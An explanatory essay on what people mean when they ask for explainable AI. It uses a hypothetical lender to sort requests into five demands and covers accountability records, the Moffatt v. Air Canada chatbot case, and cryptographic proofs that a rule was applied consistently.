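# What people mean when they ask for explainable AI, and how to answer each demand

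## Why a request for explainable AI is unclear

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to give people an understandable account of a system or its outputs. Regulators, customers and engineers all tend to ask for explainability in the same words. Suppose a bank buys a system that decides which loan applications to approve, and five people each tell the bank, "We need this system to be explainable."

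| Who is asking | The question behind the request | The demand |
|---|---|---|
| A financial regulator with a pile of complaints about refusals | Who answers for it? | Accountability |
| The head of lending, who loses money on every bad approval | What catches its mistakes? | Redundancy |
| A branch manager in a farming district, where income arrives at harvest | Were cases like ours in its training data? | Data diversity |
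| An applicant whom the system turned down | What makes its output change? | Input-output understanding |
| An engineer looking at a batch of approved loans that went bad | Why did it go wrong? | Failure analysis |

A chart of the facts that weighed most in a refusal might help the applicant, but it is no use to the regulator, who needs a party to hold responsible. The head of lending could have a sound second check without anyone understanding the system. The branch manager's answer is in the old loan files that the developer used to build the system. It is therefore useful to distinguish the demand, meaning what the requester needs, from the words of the request. These five categories of demand are a practical convenience, not an established taxonomy, and other classifications differ. *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)* (Bryson, 2019) sorts by type of explanation and lists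 six.

### The basic terms

A model is a mathematical procedure that turns an input into an output. In machine learning, a developer collects a large set of examples, called the training data, instead of writing the model's rules by hand. Each example usually pairs an input with the correct output. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples well. For the bank, an example would be a past application and a record of whether the borrower repaid. The items in the application, such as income or the number of late payments, are called input features. The model might produce a probability of repayment, and a decision rule then approves all applicants whose probability is above some threshold.

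Models learn whatever correlations their training examples contain. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) imagines an image classifier trained on images in which the only orange objects are basketballs. The classifier may label every orange object a basketball, and it will still score well on test images from the same collection.

A model is a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs but can't follow what happens in between. Even the model's developers often can't follow it. They choose the design and the learning environment but typically don't set the values of particular parameters, as Newman notes in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*. How opaque a model is also depends on who is looking at it, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) includes this in its definition of a black box.

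One way to deal with a black box is to avoid it by building a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of rules. The other is to apply a separate method to the finished model to explain its output, which gives a post-hoc explanation. The familiar kind is feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it contributed to the output. Another kind points to similar cases. For example, it might explain why a tumour was classified as malignant by showing other malignant tumours that the model represents in a very similar way. A post-hoc explanation can be useful without describing how the model works, so people who rely on one need to ask about its faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what produced the output.

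The two words that cause the most trouble are explainability and interpretability. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, asked 15 practitioners and researchers in language technology to define and distinguish the terms, and found no consensus. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, consulted a dictionary, concluded that "explain" and "interpret" are synonyms in English, and used the terms interchangeably. They also noted that some practitioners use "interpretability" for explaining the whole algorithm to an expert and "explainability" for explaining one decision to an end user. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, explainable AI approximates a black box from outside, while interpretable AI is transparent in itself.

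Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found that authors still disagree on whether "interpretability" and "explainability" mean different things. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) reports the same inconsistency within a single medical specialty, where it extends to "transparency" as well. It is simplest to use "interpretability" for how far a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, including what happens inside it, and to keep "explainability" as the loose term that requesters use.

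### An old word with more than one job

The confusion over explainable AI is older than modern neural networks, whose parameters mean almost nothing to a human reader. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, developers built expert systems, programs that imitated the reasoning of specialists in fields such as medicine and geology by applying rules people had written down. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) recount in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that the builders of these systems soon wanted explanations for two separate reasons. Developers needed them for testing, and end users needed them before they would trust the program.

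Because the rules in an expert system were explicit, the program could print a trace of every rule it had applied. Developers found the trace long and hard to interpret, and users could make little of it because the steps didn't resemble the way a human expert would think about the case. Some researchers rebuilt the rule bases so that the reasoning looked more familiar, and this work ran into the early 1990s. By then the boom in expert systems was effectively over, and few others took up the idea. I think this is the most instructive episode in the history of the word, because a complete record of the reasoning was available on request and it still wasn't what either developers or users had asked for.

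Interest in explainable AI revived in 2016, which Beaudouin and colleagues attribute to several causes. Deep-learning researchers needed tools to make sense of their networks' results, and industrial firms wanted explainability for safety-critical products. The European Union had also just adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which made explanation a legal and human-rights matter. Engineers with puzzling results, citizens with legal grievances and manufacturers seeking safety certification therefore began using the same word for different needs at about the same time. When a House of Lords committee took evidence on AI in 2017, its witnesses used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability", sometimes interchangeably, and the committee chose "intelligibility" to cover them all.

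### Interpretability as several ideas

Lipton made the best-known case that no single concept underlies requests for explainable AI. People ordinarily evaluate a model by comparing its predictions with the right answers and computing a score. Anyone who also wants an interpretation must care about something the score leaves out. Lipton searched the research literature for what that something was and found diverse and sometimes conflicting answers.

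Trust is the most common reason researchers give for wanting explainable AI, and the least clear. If trust means confidence that the model will perform well, high enough accuracy justifies it and interpretation adds nothing. If it means being comfortable handing over control, it depends on which cases the model gets wrong. Relying on a model that errs only where people would also err adds no new mistakes, but a model that fails on cases people find easy may always need supervision. Trust can also mean simply feeling at ease with something familiar. Other researchers wanted clues about causes, assurance that the model would still work when conditions changed, or evidence that its decisions were fair.

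The properties that supposedly make a model interpretable are just as mixed. Lipton separated three senses of transparency:

- Simulatability means that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability means that each part of the model, including each input and parameter, has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will arrive at a unique solution.

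A model can have one kind of transparency and lack another. Linear models, which add up weighted inputs, have a reputation for being interpretable, and the mathematics of training them is well understood. But no one could work through a linear model with thousands of inputs, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow. Even a single weight can mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has information about old age or weak immunity. Lipton adds that human beings have none of the three kinds of transparency. When asked for their reasons, people give a post-hoc explanation, and the process that produces it may be distinct from the one that made the decision. A system could therefore be "as explainable as a person" without being transparent in any of these ways.

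### Who is asking why

Preece and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement among the people who ask for explanations, and described four communities. Developers want explanations for quality assurance, so that they can test and debug their systems. Theorists want to understand how neural networks work in general. Ethicists, among whom Preece and colleagues count lawyers, journalists and politicians, want assurance of fairness and a basis for accountability. Users want help deciding whether to act on an output, or justifying the action afterwards.

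They borrowed a distinction from software engineering to sort out what each community wants. Verification checks whether the builders built the system right, and validation checks whether they built the right system. Developers and theorists lean towards verification, so they want methods that expose a model's workings. Users and ethicists lean towards validation, for which a post-hoc account of what the system does is often enough. The authors admit that this risks overgeneralizing, and their own example shows why. When an insurance company uses an AI tool to price policies, they count the employee at the screen, the company's director and the client all as users. A client who wants a lower premium and a director who wants to defend the pricing need different things, so knowing which community is asking narrows down what the request means but doesn't settle it.

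One paper about what people mean when they ask an AI "why?" also covers data diversity and redundancy, which go beyond explanation. Both concern ways a system can fail because of what it lacks. Skewed training data can leave a model unable to detect a prejudice that everyone outside it knows about. For dangers that nobody has foreseen, the paper notes proposals to run a portfolio of models so that one can make up for another's weakness.

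### What people said in interviews

For *What Do People Really Want When They Say They Want "Explainable AI?"*, Brennen (2020) asked 60 stakeholders that question in 40 interviews and 2 focus groups over nine months. One of the two main findings was that the lack of consistent terminology made discussion harder. The other was that people had several distinct uses in mind, including debugging models, understanding bias and building trust. Brennen concluded that these uses involve different kinds of user and probably call for different explanation strategies, and that existing tools serve some uses better than others. These initial, qualitative findings show that the uses differ, but not how common each one is.

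Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed fewer people and reported more of what they said. Their 18 participants were mid-career or senior professionals, all with postgraduate degrees and experience of AI or autonomous systems. Each answered seven prepared questions, with follow-ups, in an interview that averaged 23 minutes. The researchers expected everyone to want explanations, and better ones than they were getting, but only about half did. The consent form began with the statement that people call AI systems black boxes and cannot develop trust in them by understanding how they work, which if anything should have made participants more likely to want explanations.

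What they wanted instead fits the five demands surprisingly well:

- More than half wanted to know about the data, including whether the training data matched the situation at hand. This was a commoner wish than to understand the model's inner workings.
- One participant liked to poke at a system to find out "If I change x, what's going to change in the model?"
- The same participant sometimes ran a separate analysis to see whether it agreed with the tool, which is redundancy in its simplest form.
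- Another had learned early that such systems were brittle "but did not really know why".

Participants also wanted to know how a system fails and misleads, which trainers needed to warn the people they taught. Many wanted access to a person, typically an engineer or developer they trusted, and one described sitting next to a developer and asking "a lot of dumb questions". This access is close to accountability, but an engineer who answers questions may have no duty to justify the system's decisions and may face no consequences if those decisions are bad.

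Hoffman and colleagues recruited participants through professional contacts. Sixteen of the 18 were men, and many came from military or government work, so the findings may not apply to everyone. Someone refused a bank loan, for example, cannot go and sit next to the developer. Four participants said that they or others had no need to examine technical details, eleven said that they or others sometimes did, and some said both. These answers can be consistent, because participants were speaking about other people's needs as well as their own, and all but two had worked in more than one role.

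There is some evidence of agreement. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, ran a workshop for developers, designers, policymakers and legal experts, and found that the discussion groups' own definitions of explainability had a notably consistent focus, with most referring to context. But people can agree that an explanation depends on its context and still need quite different things from it. Newman describes a 2020 study of 20 organizations that struggled to implement explainability, mainly because they were unclear about its objectives.

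### Methods ahead of definitions

Researchers have meanwhile produced many explanation methods. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that the field developed methods too early, before it had clear objectives or ways to tell whether a method met them. Of the 617 explainability papers they examined from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, 77% proposed a new method and 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve.

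A language model read each paper and answered the same 20 yes-or-no questions about it. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. That error rate could change the 11% figure a good deal, but it would hardly account for the difference between 11% and 77%.

The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. The respondents named 40 methods. About 59% had wanted to understand patterns in data, the same share had wanted to increase trust, and 53% had wanted to debug a model; only 9% mentioned complying with regulations. They more often chose a method because it was easy to implement (53%) or popular (47%) than because rigorous research supported it (29%). About 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. About three quarters said the methods had helped at least moderately, which is some evidence that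 the tools are useful, though people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer the survey.

Engineers found neural-network designs that performed well long before anyone had a theory of them, and theory is still catching up. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability is different, because those engineers could measure whether predictions improved and explainability has no equivalent measure of progress. This seems right. Whoever asks for explainable AI has to decide what the explanations are for before anyone can measure whether they are getting better.

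Even a well-defined explanation method can fail to give people what they need. A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output, and researchers can define its aim precisely as finding the smallest such change. It can be faithful to the model and still tell a refused applicant that the loan would have been approved if they were ten years younger. That is useless to an applicant who wants to know what to do next, though a regulator investigating age discrimination might find it very useful.

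## Finding out which demand is being made

The simplest way to find out what a requester needs is to ask about their work or their problem without using the word "explainable". Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Stakeholders’ Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, interviewed 71 people at 10 private organizations who develop or use large language models. Most of them used "transparency", "explainability" and "accountability" as though the meanings were obvious, and distinguished the terms only when prompted. One participant believed that a transparent system would necessarily produce fair outputs.

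The interviews lasted about 45 minutes on average and started with people's daily work and concerns. Some needs came up only in that opening part. Developers, for instance, said they needed to know which customers' data they had the right to use, but they didn't connect this with explainability. Balayn and colleagues advise researchers to ask about explainability and transparency directly, and also to study information needs without mentioning either term.

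Asking people whether they want an explanation doesn't help much. They tend to say yes because they see no disadvantage in it, which *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Klünder, 2025) calls the "why-not mentality". A company that acts on every yes may build explanations that nobody uses.

### The example of a lender

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. It bought its model from an outside developer, who trained it on the lender's past loans. The model predicts repayment, as the bank's does, and its output automatically decides every application.

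At this volume, a fault in 1% of applications affects 100 people a month, and an employee who reads a few files a day could easily miss it. The lender also can't see all of its mistakes, because it eventually learns which approved borrowers failed to repay but never learns which refused applicants would have repaid.

### Five questions to ask

When someone asks this lender for an explainable system, the lender can put five questions to them, in this order:

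1. What would you do with the answer?
2. Which decision would it change?
3. Is your concern about one case or the whole system?
4. Are you asking about something that has happened or something that might happen?
5. What kind of answer would leave you unsatisfied?

The question about intended use comes first because it distinguishes most of the demands. Someone who would file a complaint needs a different answer from someone who would repair the model. Many people will reply that they just want to understand the system better, so the next question is whether an explanation would change any decision. If it wouldn't, the person may want reasons for their own sake, or may have said yes to an explanation only because they saw no reason to refuse.

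The question about scope matches the distinction between local explanations, which cover a single output, and global explanations, which cover the whole model. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) propose that knowing a person's purpose helps determine which kind they need. They base this on their experience with developers, industry and regulators, and call for studies to test it. They add that one person can have several purposes. A doctor might want to know both whether a model complies with regulations and whether to act on its prediction for a particular patient.

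Questions about what a system did and what it will do can be hard to tell apart when both begin with "why". *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) gives the example of a robot that patrols a nuclear waste store. An operator might ask why it went to one waypoint instead of another, and a record of its sensor readings and plans can answer that. A safety inspector might ask why it can't go to a spot too close to a waste drum. The inspector wants to know that the robot will never choose to go there, so someone has to test how it responds when told to.

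The final question is useful when the replies to the other questions are vague. It works best when people have a specific poor answer to react to, such as a chart of the factors that weighed most in a refusal.

| Demand | What the person would do with the answer | Scope | Direction | What would leave them unsatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Complain, seek redress or impose a penalty | One case or the system | Mostly back | A description of the model that names nobody responsible |
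| Redundancy | Decide whether to rely on the system or add a check | The system | Forward | A reason for each past error and nothing to catch the next one |
| Data diversity | Decide whether to use the system for a particular group | The system | Forward | A good accuracy score averaged over everyone |
| Input-output understanding | Change an input or predict an output | Often one case | Either | The name of someone to complain to |
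| Failure analysis | Repair the system, withdraw it or leave it running | A case or a batch | Back, then forward | A list of the affected cases with no cause |

Software engineers already have templates for this kind of conversation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025) summarizes one with four questions: to whom to explain, what to explain, in what situation, and who does the explaining. These are good questions once it is clear that the person needs an explanation, but they don't cover what the person will do with it or whether they need something else instead. For example, someone who needs redundancy may be better served by a second reviewer.

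### Sorting five requests

A refused loan applicant writes to the lender to ask for an explanation. On the phone, they say they plan to reapply in the spring and want to know whether paying off a credit card first would help. Their question is about one case and a future decision, so the demand is for input-output understanding. *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements* (Chen and Storchan, 2021) distinguishes the statement that an applicant without enough income won't get the loan from the statement that this applicant would get it if their income rose. The two are easy to confuse, but only the second helps someone planning to reapply.

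Another applicant might send an identical letter because the lender recorded their income wrongly. This person wants to reach someone who can overturn the refusal, which is a demand for accountability.

The financial regulator has received 60 complaints and must decide whether to take action against the lender or the developer. A technical report would not satisfy it if each company still blamed the other, so it is demanding accountability for what the whole system has already done. But when the lender asks which decision the answer would change, the regulator adds that it would close the case sooner if the refusals came from a fault that somebody had already fixed, so it is also asking for a failure analysis.

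The lender's operations manager asks to see why the model approves each loan, and plans to have two employees read the explanations and stop bad loans before the money goes out. If each employee can read 20 files a day, they will get through about 840 in a month with 21 working days, less than a tenth of the applications. The manager needs something that picks out suspicious approvals and holds the payment. This is a demand for redundancy, and explaining every approval would mostly give the employees more to read.

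A community group represents newcomers to the country who have short credit histories. It asks the lender to explain how the model treats them, so that it can advise them whether to apply. The group needs to know how many of the past loans in the training data went to newcomers. An accuracy score for all applicants wouldn't be enough, since newcomers might make up a tiny share of them. This is a demand for data diversity. One member then says the group would still object if the lender refused newcomers more often than other people who were just as likely to repay. That is a demand for equal treatment, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the five categories.

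Finally, an engineer at the developer wants explanations for a batch of approved loans that went bad, to help decide whether to repair the model or withdraw it. This is a demand for failure analysis. A chart might show that the model relied heavily on time in a job, but the engineer also needs to know how it came to do so. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, likewise distinguish explanations of how a model used the attributes of a case from those that also cover how the training data produced the model. They argue that if a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, the people in charge need the fuller kind, because it may suggest where else the system will make the same mistake.

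The regulator and the community group each turned out to want two things. The lender should write these down as separate demands and decide what would count as an adequate answer to each. Otherwise, it may meet one demand and consider the whole request closed.

### When people cannot say what they need

Real requesters often can't answer as clearly as these imaginary ones. Sporsem and colleagues followed a team in Norway for 18 months as it developed a model to predict infants' risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from three-minute videos. They interviewed the developers eight times, observed ten of their meetings and spent 73 hours with clinicians at the hospital. Three clinicians tried the system with nine infants.

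The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need to trust the model. The clinicians couldn't say, even when shown mock-ups, so the developers showed them predictions without explanations and waited for questions. The clinicians barely reacted to the first prediction, which matched their own view. For the second infant, the model gave a risk of 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them asked if she could see what the model had seen in the video, to find out if they were "thinking alike".

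The developers then watched the clinicians settle a disagreement among themselves by replaying ten seconds of video together. This gave the developers the idea for a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch, which the clinicians used to find passages to rewatch. When the model put the eighth infant's risk at 76% and the clinicians thought it was low, they rewatched the video and did another movement assessment. They still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

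The developers had expected the clinicians to want technical detail, and later realized that they themselves were the ones who wanted it. The clinicians' need looks closer to redundancy, since they used the model as a second assessment to compare with their own. The study can't show that the graph improved anyone's treatment, because the clinicians saw each prediction only after deciding what to do next. It does show that a working prototype can reveal what people need when asking them directly does not. The lender could learn a lot by giving loan officers a trial version for two weeks and writing down their questions.

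Realistic scenarios take fewer resources. *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?* (Taylor, Jay and colleagues, 2022) is an interview study. According to Luckcuck and colleagues, the researchers presented 16 stakeholders with scenarios, asked what information they would want, and compared the replies with the way people explain things. The lender could ask its regulator to imagine that refusals in one town had doubled in a week, and to list what it would need from the lender by Friday.

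It also matters when the requester first sees a list of categories. Klünder compared two focus groups, 18 interviews and 188 usable survey responses about ordinary personnel software at a German IT consulting company. Interviews produced the largest number of distinct needs for the time people spent. Interviewees named more needs, and more varied ones, when they talked freely before seeing the categories. Those interviews were also longer, averaging about 16 minutes, compared with 12 for people who saw the categories from the start, so the extra time may explain part of the difference. Even so, it seems sensible not to show the requester the five demands until they have finished talking. The result in favour of interviews doesn't contradict the hospital study, because Klünder didn't test observing people at work.

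In a study at Daimler Truck, *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) asked eight practitioners to think aloud while they worked out explainability requirements for a driver-assistance feature. "RE" stands for requirements engineering, the part of software development that establishes what a system must do. The practitioners had no shared idea of what an explanation was, and their brainstorming drifted towards performance and safety, which were more familiar. They then struggled to write testable requirements, and when they checked them, they often discussed the wording instead of whether an explanation would help its user. These findings are preliminary and come from one company, and the participants were all engineers or researchers, not drivers. But the findings suggest that careful drafting won't fix a demand that was unclear at the start.

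### What other schemes separate

*What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. The fairness type covers the community group's wish for equal treatment. Responsibility corresponds to accountability, and rationale is close to input-output understanding. The data type overlaps with data diversity, but it also covers which facts about a person went into a decision.

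Two of the ICO's explanation types, fairness and impact, have no direct counterpart among the five demands. The ICO treats representative data as only one part of fairness, alongside the model's design, its outcomes for different groups and the training of the staff who use it. The lender could collect thousands of newcomers' loan records and still refuse reliable newcomers too often. Anyone who hears a complaint about equal treatment should therefore record it as a complaint about equal treatment. The ICO also divides each type into process and outcome, so "we tested the system carefully" and "this is why we refused you" count as different answers. Its scheme has no separate type for redundancy or failure analysis, probably because it is mainly for justifying a decision to the person affected.

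Bryson sorts explanations by what a supplier can provide. Five of the six kinds are useful: an account of the human actions behind the system, the results of trying altered inputs, logs of inputs and decisions, a model that people can read, and a simpler model fitted to an opaque one. The useless kind is an account of what every weight in a neural network does. Bryson argues that auditors examining a bank ask for its accounts, not a map of its employees' synapses. The scheme also separates the results of altered inputs from logs, which people easily confuse. Trying altered inputs helps an applicant who plans to reapply see what would change the decision, and logs help an engineer see what the system received and did. Because the scheme lists possible answers, it is most useful once the lender knows which demand is being made.

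The stakeholder model in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* by Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) starts from people's needs. Drawing on more than 100 publications, they listed almost 30 things that people want from AI systems and matched each to users, developers, affected parties, deployers or regulators. Most of the publications only asserted that explainability research would help to meet these needs, and few tested it.

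Langer and colleagues also distinguish between whether a need is met and whether the person can tell that it is. The training data might include plenty of newcomers while the community group has no way to find out. In that case the lender needs to publish figures, and collecting more data would be a waste of effort. The distinction is useful for all five demands. Their model is less convincing where it treats human understanding of the system as the general way to meet needs, since redundancy doesn't depend on that understanding.

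*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) classifies each need by its target, role and justification. The target is what has to change: the AI system, the explanation method, the explanation itself, the people who use it or an institution. The role is what the need is for, such as gaining knowledge, guiding action or preventing harm. The justification is why the need matters, which may be a technical fact, usefulness, an ethical value or a higher rule such as the law. The target is the most practical of these for the lender, because unequal refusals are a fault in the system that a better refusal letter can't correct. Identifying the justification guards against treating an ethical obligation as one more score to trade off against accuracy.

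### Whether the demands are really separate

*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* argues that many of the things people want from explainable AI depend on one another, and maps them in two graphs. An arrow from one need to another means the first must be met before anyone can meaningfully pursue the second. Such dependencies may make sorting the demands look artificial.

One graph is about human oversight. A person can be responsible for overseeing a system only if they know enough about the situation, can affect the outcome, control their own actions and have suitable intentions. The paper links these conditions to explanations that the person can understand and act on in time. The other graph is about legal audits, where institutional needs such as legal compliance come after properties of the system because an auditor has to establish those properties first. *Unifying VXAI*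 (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, reports that its seven criteria can't always be separated, which is a similar problem on a smaller scale. For example, an explanation that highlights an entire image is complete but useless, because it doesn't single anything out.

The lender could easily face this problem. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 300 self-employed applicants in one month because it received their monthly income where it expected their annual income. Under the contract, the lender is responsible for the data it sends, and the developer for the software that processes it. The regulator can't tell which company is accountable for the error until a failure analysis shows where the figures went wrong.

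The dependency has limits, though, because the regulator can make the lender answer to the 300 applicants from the first day, whatever the cause, and leave the two companies to divide the cost once the analysis is finished. The dependency can also run the other way, because if neither company has to answer for errors, they have little reason to keep logs or let an investigator see them.

Two demands can be different even if one depends on the other. The engineer could complete an excellent failure analysis while the applicants still have nobody to complain to, and the lender could name a responsible executive without fixing the income error. The objection is right that the lender often can't deal with each demand in isolation, but this affects the order of the work more than how the demands are sorted.

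The two graphs are also open to dispute. The paper presents them as its authors' own judgement, one of many possible analyses, and calls for empirical tests. Its audit graph makes understandable explanations a prerequisite for establishing the system's properties. That seems too strong, because the paper itself notes that most of these properties have established measures that don't rely on explanations. For example, an auditor can compare the lender's refusal rates for newcomers and other applicants without understanding the model.

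After the five questions, the lender should ask itself what it would need to have in place before it could answer this person. For the regulator, that includes logs of the model's inputs and outputs. If the lender starts keeping these logs in June, it may be unable to investigate a refusal from March.

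## When the demand is for accountability

The lender's regulator, with its 60 complaints, and the applicant whose income the lender recorded wrongly both need someone who has to answer to them. A widely used definition by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a regulator, an ombudsman or a company's own board. A lender that publishes a detailed report on its model but takes no questions isn't accountable to anyone.

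*From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) builds on Bovens's work with six questions: who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, why, and by what mechanism. The lender is accountable to the applicant whose income was wrong for one refusal. The standards are credit law and the lender's own policy, the purpose is to correct a mistake, and the mechanism is a complaint. The lender is accountable to the regulator for a pattern of refusals, and the mechanism is an investigation that can end in a penalty.

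People often disagree about whom an institution should be accountable to without noticing. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) gives the example of the World Bank, which is very accountable to the governments that authorize it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. Its defenders and critics can talk past each other because they have different groups in mind. Similarly, the lender could hold the developer to every clause of their contract and report to its board each month, while refused applicants get an email they can't reply to.

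Accountability also differs from blame. Lechterman cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that people can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine did even if they weren't responsible for it. A company may therefore have to answer for its software's output even if nobody there intended it or can explain it.

### Liability without an explanation

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to a chatbot on the site, people who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. According to another page, the airline didn't accept claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for flights there and back and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

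British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

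Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, so the decision doesn't explain how the chatbot produced its answer. The tribunal didn't need that explanation to decide that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to be accurate. A screenshot of the chatbot's statement, the page that contradicted it, and an email in which the airline admitted to "misleading words" were enough.

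Missing evidence also counted against the airline. Air Canada's defence based on its contract terms failed because it never produced them. It also did not say what the bereavement fare was, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 each way, reasoning that the airline would have produced a different figure if it had one.

This is a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, and the error was unusually easy to see. Someone refused a loan, by contrast, sees only the refusal, which may be correct. Still, the case shows that a forum can hold a company liable without understanding its system, if the forum can establish what the system did and what it should have done. Some areas of law require even less. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) note in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that under US product liability law, a person injured by a badly designed product can recover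 damages without an inquiry into how the manufacturer chose the design.

### What has to exist

The lender must first name someone to answer for the model's decisions, such as the head of lending. That person needs the authority to overturn a refusal, suspend the model and pay compensation, and must answer to applicants even when the developer caused the fault.

It also needs records. For each application, these should include:

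- the data that the model received, and where each item came from
- the version of the model and the approval threshold in use that day
- the model's output and the resulting decision
- anything people did, such as correcting an entry, overriding a refusal or changing the threshold, with names and times

Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a doctor who never wrote down the reasons for a diagnosis can still give some if a patient sues, whereas an AI system can store its inputs and outputs exactly, but only if its designers decide in advance that it should.

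Suppose the applicant earns $42,000 a year but the lender recorded $24,000. The model estimated a 78% probability of repayment, below the 85% required for approval. When the lender reruns the same version of the model with the correct income, the estimate rises to 91%. The rerun shows that the lender's mistake caused the refusal, and nobody had to look inside the model. If the developer had since replaced that version, the lender could test only the new model, which wouldn't establish why it refused the loan in March.

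The applicant then needs a way to contest the decision with a person who can see the record and change the outcome, and a way to appeal elsewhere if that person says no. Lechterman calls the lack of routes to appeal and redress "a glaring source of injustice".

Finally, accountability requires a remedy. The lender could correct this applicant's file and offer the loan on the terms available in March. If the applicant has since borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, the lender could pay the extra interest. The regulator might order the lender to reopen every refusal that involved the same kind of data-entry mistake.

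### Explanation, statistics and guarantees

A forum also needs a way to judge the records it examines. Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare three tools for this: explanation, statistical evidence and theoretical guarantees.

"Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation" defines an explanation narrowly, as an answer to at least one of three questions: what the main factors in a decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. An investigator can often answer these by varying the inputs and watching the output, without the company having to reveal how its model works.

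Explanation is most useful when nobody can list in advance every factor that should affect a decision, or when some of the inputs may be wrong. It suits the applicant whose income was recorded incorrectly, for example. But explanations take engineering work, and strictly requiring one for every decision could push a company towards a less accurate system that is easier to explain.

Statistical evidence measures how a system performs across many cases. It works best when people can define a bad outcome precisely and can tolerate some cases of it while they count them. Suppose the lender refuses 30% of newcomers to the country and 20% of other applicants who are just as likely to repay. Among 1,000 newcomers, that is about 100 extra refusals. A regulator can act on that figure, but can't use it to tell which of the 300 refused newcomers should have received a loan. As Doshi-Velez and colleagues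 say, such evidence can't settle who was at fault in a particular decision.

A forum can start with statistics and then demand an explanation. In certain US discrimination cases, including some about jobs and housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes a group are enough to require the decision-maker to explain itself. Producing those statistics requires a record of who belongs to the group. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that the law should let companies collect this information, but only to check their systems, because a model can infer a characteristic such as age from other data even when that characteristic is left out.

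A theoretical guarantee is a proof that a system has a particular property. In a lottery, for example, nobody can usefully explain why one ticket won, but people can accept the draw as fair if they know it followed the agreed procedure. Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider guarantees the gold standard where they are available, but a guarantee requires a problem and a solution that people can state completely in formal terms. That rules out a guarantee that a system makes good lending decisions, but not one that it applies the same rule to everyone.

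### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

A refused applicant may suspect that the lender used a stricter rule for them, or changed the rule after seeing their application. Publishing the lender's model would expose a trade secret and help dishonest applicants game it, and might not settle the matter. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll and his co-authors, quoted by Williams and colleagues, argued that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

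In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll and colleagues proposed a way to prove procedural regularity, their term for when a decision-maker fixes a rule in advance and applies it consistently. Their method uses two cryptographic tools. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The lender publishes a string of characters that doesn't reveal the rule but ties the lender to it. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

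Call the rule *f*, the applicant's data *x* and the decision *y*. In simplified form, the procedure works like this:

1. Before it accepts applications, the lender picks a random secret number *r*, computes *c* = Commit(*f*, *r*) and publishes *c*. The random number stops outsiders from guessing possible rules and checking whether they produce *c*.
2. The applicant submits *x*, and the lender computes *y* = *f*(*x*).
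3. The lender sends the applicant *y* and a proof that it knows some *f* and *r* for which both *c* = Commit(*f*, *r*) and *f*(*x*) = *y*.
4. The applicant's software, or an ombudsman's, checks the proof using only *c*, *x* and *y*.
5. If a regulator has the legal power to see the rule, the lender reveals *f* and *r* to it, and the regulator recomputes *c* to confirm that this is the committed rule.

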